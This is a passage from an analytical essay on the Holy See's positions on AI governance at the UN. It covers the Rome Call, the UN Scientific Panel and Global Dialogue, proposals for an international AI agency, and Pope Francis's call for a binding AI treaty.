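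The case also shows that Caccia's worry about "medicine for the rich" depends on what patients had before. In a city with plenty of doctors, wealthy patients could pay to see one while everyone else talked to the machine, but in a district with no doctor, the same system might be the first medical advice people could get. Gill (2025), in *Opening Statement at ECOSOC Special Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*, gave an example of the second situation from Benin, where clinicians had tested a portable ultrasound device whose AI detected tuberculosis in 93% of people who had it. He said it outperformed human experts and needed no laboratory. The 93% figure doesn't show how many healthy people the device wrongly flagged, but the test is good evidence that AI can narrow a gap in health care. It doesn't refute Caccia, because clinicians ran the test and he was objecting to services with no human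 alternative.

### Objections and replies

The regulator's list supports a common criticism of AI ethics, that broad principles do not settle conflicts between them. Transparency can conflict with accuracy, and protecting privacy can conflict with checking for bias, but Caccia listed the Rome Call's principles without ranking them. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a related point in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that medicine can work with general principles because doctors share the aim of helping patients and have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability. He found that AI development lacked all of these.

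A defender of Caccia could answer that constitutions also contain broad and conflicting rights, which courts have learned to apply. This is a fair reply, but it depends mostly on the institutions that interpret the principles. Caccia said common principles should guide bodies such as the UN's planned scientific panel and dialogue, neither of which is a court.

Critics can also point out that a voluntary pledge carries no penalty for a company that breaks it. The Vatican could not impose one on Microsoft or IBM because it has no direct regulatory power, as KVIA notes. Some in the Church also doubt that ethical codes are enough. A week before Leo released his encyclical, the head of a papal academy predicted that the pope would show such a code to be insufficient, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB) in *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026).

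Caccia's argument largely withstands this objection because he did not offer the Rome Call as a substitute for law. He described it as an ethical basis for "future regulatory frameworks" and a help to lawmakers. The lack of penalties does weaken the Call as evidence, however, because a company may sign a principle it can break without penalty and then lobby against a law that would enforce it.

States may also not share a religious account of the human person. Caccia partly avoided this problem at the UN by defending dignity without theology, but it returns when he is more specific about human nature. On 7 May he asked for guardrails that protect "the social dimension of human nature". A government that gives more weight to individual choice could reasonably ask why it should regulate on that basis, and may see no problem if patients prefer a machine to a receptionist.

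The last criticism came up at Georgetown, where speakers acknowledged that *Magnifica Humanitas* offers moral guidance without specific policies. Anna Rowlands, a scholar of Catholic social thought who belongs to a Vatican department, defended this. "The task of the church is not to offer solutions," she said (National Catholic Reporter, 2026), adding that people could still find them by reasoning through the questions together. Her reply suits an encyclical better than Caccia's statements at the UN, where delegations negotiate wording and a diplomat who supports regulation can expect to be asked which regulation he or she means.

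The encyclical also contains somewhat more rules than this exchange suggests. In the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo describes the Church's social teaching as containing "concrete guidelines for action", and he sets at least one firm limit, that people may not hand lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Outside war, a regulator would have to work out which decisions count as irreversible. Booking an appointment does not, but sending home a patient with an undiagnosed heart attack might.

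The Church will have to answer some of these questions for itself. In an interview about the encyclical, Georgetown University lists hospitals, schools and social services among the Catholic institutions that should now put the encyclical's principles into practice. A Catholic hospital that buys an AI system for first consultations will need to decide how many errors to accept and who is responsible for them, whether or not its government has passed a law.

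## The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the call for a binding treaty

On 6 May 2025 Caccia said that the ethical principles behind AI regulation could also guide the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Governments were still negotiating what the two bodies would do. They settled on a panel that reviews evidence and a dialogue in which governments and others compare policies. Neither body can make rules. The Holy See has also supported an international AI organisation and a binding treaty, which could go further, but speakers other than Caccia made those proposals.

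| | What it can do | Power over states | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Review research and report on it each year | None | Members in office since February 2026 |
| Global Dialogue | Let governments, companies and others exchange views | None | First met in July 2026 |
| International AI organisation | Carry out the mandate its founders give it, such as sharing research or setting standards | Depends on the mandate | A Holy See proposal |
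| Binding treaty | Create legal duties | Binds the states that join | A request by Pope Francis |

### What governments created

Governments promised the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. Eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set their terms by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI. The United States, which later objected to both bodies, did not block it.

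The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Applicants and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

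Once a year the panel must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The members could report, for instance, that hiring software tends to reject older applicants, but they could not tell governments to ban the software. The Assembly also gave them no power to test systems or make companies hand over unpublished data, which is a serious limit because the companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it.

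The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safety, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. Each year two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, which governments do not have to approve. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, in time for the Assembly's review of the Compact. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

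The Assembly provided no new budget for either body, so the Secretary-General has to find staff within existing resources. Governments, foundations and companies may donate if they do so publicly.

Caccia's idea that shared ethical principles could guide both bodies suits the Dialogue better than the panel. The Dialogue's agenda includes the ethical implications of AI, and its participants may argue for any policy. The principles the Assembly set for the panel are independence, scientific rigour, a mix of disciplines and inclusive participation. They overlap a little with the Rome Call's principles of impartiality and inclusion, but they concern how the panel works, not what AI should be for. The panel may not prescribe policy, but it can still use ethics to decide which harms to study.

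### The vote on the panel's members

The Secretary-General chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, Newsday reported.

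The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so her objection makes more sense as a warning about what they might lead to.

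Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate raised a more general concern about trust and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

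Spain's delegate, speaking also for Costa Rica, gave the most direct answer to the Americans. He said AI creates an interdependence that requires rules "that no State can build by itself". Pope Francis had made much the same argument for a treaty two years earlier.

### What Holy See diplomats have said about the two bodies

Archbishop Balestrero commented first, telling a UN commission in Geneva on 9 April 2025 that governments' ongoing drafting of the panel's terms was "a first step in the right direction" (Balestrero, 2025). He was also concerned that a few companies control the main AI applications, and said that every legal entity should remain accountable for its use of AI and the consequences. A scientific panel could describe that concentration of power but not reduce it, so he presumably expected further steps.

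Before the first Dialogue, in a statement the Holy See Mission published, the delegation called the preparations "a key opportunity" to draw attention to AI's implications, including ethical ones.

Caccia had moved to Washington by 19 June 2026, when the Assembly held its first session with the panel's co-chairs, and Msgr. Marco Formica spoke for the delegation. In the text published by the Holy See (2026), Formica welcomed the panel's mission. Citing Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said the panel is needed because nobody can yet fully predict what new technologies will do, which makes their long-term effects on people hard to assess. He described a rigorous assessment of AI as "an act of responsibility" and rejected the idea that it holds back progress. He also spoke of a "widening gap" between the speed of the technology and the slower development of national and international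 rules, but did not say what kind of rules should close it.

This statement is easy to confuse with Caccia's speech of 6 May 2025. Two days after the statement, the Religious of the Assumption, a Catholic religious order, published *The Vatican's Call for a More Human-Centred AI* (2026), which still describes Caccia as Permanent Observer and reports an address at the UN. The words it attributes to him, about fraternity and critical thinking, match the 2025 speech.

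The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Balestrero spoke on the second day, and de Carvalho reports that he called for the change AI is bringing to be met with "a political response that is commensurate with its magnitude". He argued that robust governance allows technical progress to serve everyone, and denied that it means obstructing AI for its own sake.

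He mainly argued that only persons can be fully morally responsible for an act, so people must oversee every critical choice that an automated system makes. He said accountability should extend from a system's developers to those who deploy it, at every stage of its life. He added that the world lacks both ethical frameworks and "institutions capable of addressing such challenges". He said this at the Dialogue, a new UN institution for AI, which suggests he did not think the Dialogue was enough. De Carvalho's report mentions common frameworks and international cooperation but no request for a treaty.

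### Gallagher's organisation and Petrini's agency

Archbishop Gallagher made the Holy See's best-known institutional proposal in the General Assembly on 26 September 2023, a year before governments adopted the Compact. According to UN News, he said the Holy See supported an international organisation for AI that would promote "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". Although the purpose he gave is peaceful, the United Nations summary places the proposal beside his remarks on autonomous weapons.

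His wording resembles the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which includes spreading knowledge about peaceful uses of nuclear energy among the agency's tasks. The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites, but Gallagher did not ask for inspectors. An organisation limited to sharing information would have little power over states or companies, though it could help poorer countries that lack researchers and computing equipment.

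In the same speech he warned that UN reform should not begin with more "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions" but should make existing ones work better. A government that disliked his proposal could have quoted this warning against it, though he could fairly answer that no existing UN body had AI as its main business.

A year later, Sister Raffaella Petrini, then secretary general of the administration that runs Vatican City State, gave the proposed body a stronger role. At a meeting on technical standards in New Delhi on 14 October 2024, she recalled "the Holy See's proposal for an International Agency on Artificial Intelligence". She said the agency would develop "a normative and operational framework" for peaceful uses of AI, according to Vatican City State's *Vatican Delegation at the ITU Global Standard Symposium (GSS-24)* (2024). Gallagher had spoken of exchanging information,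 whereas developing a normative framework means writing standards. Petrini did not say whether the standards would bind anyone or who would pay for the agency.

Earlier that year, at a UN forum in Geneva, she had said that experts from several fields should develop a framework to regulate AI, according to Vatican City State's *May Artificial Intelligence continue to develop* (2024). The Scientific Panel brings together such experts, but it has no authority to write the framework she wanted.

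### Francis's request for a treaty

Pope Francis (2023) called for the treaty in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which the Vatican released on 14 December 2023. In the last part, he urged countries to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use" of AI "in its many forms". He discussed weapons separately, so the request was not limited to them.

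He gave AI's global scale as the reason for a treaty. States remain responsible for regulating AI at home, he wrote, but international organisations can help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. An organisation could therefore help apply the rules that a treaty made binding. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and he wanted poor and powerless people to have a say in it. He did not propose specific duties, penalties or a place to negotiate.

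Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, repeated the point when the Vatican released the message. He said that governing AI responsibly requires "effective regulations" within states as well as "multilateral agreements and binding treaties".

### Did Caccia ask for a treaty?

Caccia's published statements do not call for a binding treaty. In February 2024 he asked only for "effective regulations", a phrase Czerny had used for rules within states. The phrase is common, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

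He came closer on 6 May 2025, when he told governments, in the text published by the Holy See, that they share a duty to regulate "the use of AI in its many forms". The phrase "in its many forms" comes from Francis, who had used it about a treaty covering both the development and the use of AI. Caccia did not mention a treaty, and he did not mention development in that sentence. Governments could meet the duty he described by coordinating national laws, without signing a binding agreement.

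The omission is more noticeable because Holy See diplomats have asked for binding law elsewhere. On 25 September 2025, Gallagher (2025) asked the Security Council for "a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, in a text the Holy See (2025) published. Four days later, in the General Assembly, the delegation asked only for "clear ethical guidelines and regulatory frameworks" for AI in general (Holy See, 2025). Catholic Review reports that Caccia called AI regulation crucial in remarks on nuclear weapons, but the binding agreement he was promoting was the treaty that bans those weapons.

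Caccia did not ask for a civilian AI treaty in his two speeches of February 2024 and 6 May 2025, where such a request would most naturally appear. He may have supported one in private or on a less prominent occasion, and nothing in these texts suggests that he disagreed with Francis. He was most likely being cautious. In February 2024 governments were negotiating two non-binding texts on AI, and in May 2025 they were working out the terms of the panel and the Dialogue. A diplomat who wanted to influence those talks had little to gain from asking for a treaty that was not under discussion.

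### Pope Leo and international governance

Pope Leo has talked about international governance but has not so far adopted Francis's request. In his July 2025 message to the AI for Good summit, he urged leaders to set up a network for governing AI and asked for "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person" (Glatz, 2025). A network could be anything from regular meetings of regulators to a formal organisation.

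The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, released in May 2026, has encouraged supporters of international law. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, wrote in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the encyclical anchors international norms and "the essential role of multilateralism". But support for multilateralism is compatible with many arrangements, including the voluntary ones governments already have.

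Leo did not ask for a treaty when he presented the encyclical on 25 May. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, compared AI with nuclear energy and argued that every great technical power needs moral judgement and "public control". States control nuclear energy largely through treaties and an agency with inspectors, but he did not propose the same for AI. He said the Church has no technical answers to offer and wants to take part in the discussion. The passages from the encyclical that Formica quoted to the panel's co-chairs are about unpredictable effects and the design of systems, not treaties. On this evidence, the papal request for a binding AI treaty came from Francis.

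### Would a treaty work?

Francis's argument from scale is good. A national regulator can fine a company with offices in its country but has little power over a developer abroad who offers the same system online. Countries may also weaken their rules to attract investment if they expect their neighbours to do so. A treaty could set minimum rules that all its members had to enforce.

A treaty would also create legal duties, which the Compact does not. A government that broke the treaty would violate its obligations to the other parties, and in some countries people can rely on treaties in court. The strength of these duties would depend on the wording, since a commitment to "promote" trustworthy AI "where appropriate" would bind states to very little.

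Formica's point about the gap between technology and rules only partly supports the case for a treaty. It shows that governments need to act, but treaties are among the slowest ways to do so. Negotiations can take years, and each state then has to ratify the result. Governments can partly avoid this delay by putting general duties in the treaty and technical details in annexes that are easier to change. They did something similar for the ozone layer, with a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol two years later whose controls the parties have tightened several times.

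AI also has a partial precedent. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024 after about two years of talks, in which the Holy See took part. So a treaty need not take decades. But to reach agreement, the negotiators let each state choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for public authorities, and those companies build most AI.

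Verification is a more serious difficulty. Under the nuclear treaties, inspectors count material that is scarce and hard to make, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in minutes, and the same model can help a doctor or a fraudster. How hard verification is depends on what the treaty requires. The other parties could check whether a state had passed a transparency law and funded a regulator by reading the law and the regulator's reports. To check whether it had stopped companies from building certain systems, they would need access to data centres and company records, which governments would be much less willing to grant.

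Competition also makes states less willing to accept limits, since each may fear that a rival will refuse them, or accept them and cheat. In principle, a treaty could address this fear by binding states together, but only if the leading AI powers join. The American objection of February 2026 is therefore a bigger obstacle to a treaty than it was to the panel, because the Assembly could outvote the United States to appoint the panel's 40 experts but cannot make a state join a treaty.

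The other governments could go ahead without the United States. Any company selling in their countries would have to follow the resulting rules, wherever it was based. That would give people there some protection but do little about systems that American companies build and use at home. It would also fall short of what Francis asked for, since he addressed "the global community of nations".

In late 2026 the Holy See was still asking for international action in general terms. At a UN meeting on AI and human development on 23 September, Parolin said the international community must "govern and orient this age of change" (Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*). He warned that those with the most money and technical resources might impose their own view of reality, and said people would have to accept "the concept of limits". The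 quoted passages contain no proposal for a treaty or an agency. The Holy See has been more active in formal negotiations on weapons, and submitted a position paper to a UN conference in Geneva in November (Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

The next opportunity to seek binding rules on civilian AI is the consultations that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold, where governments could name the subjects they want such rules to cover. Resolution 79/325 does not require governments to do this, and any "common understandings" they reach will go to the Compact review as advice.
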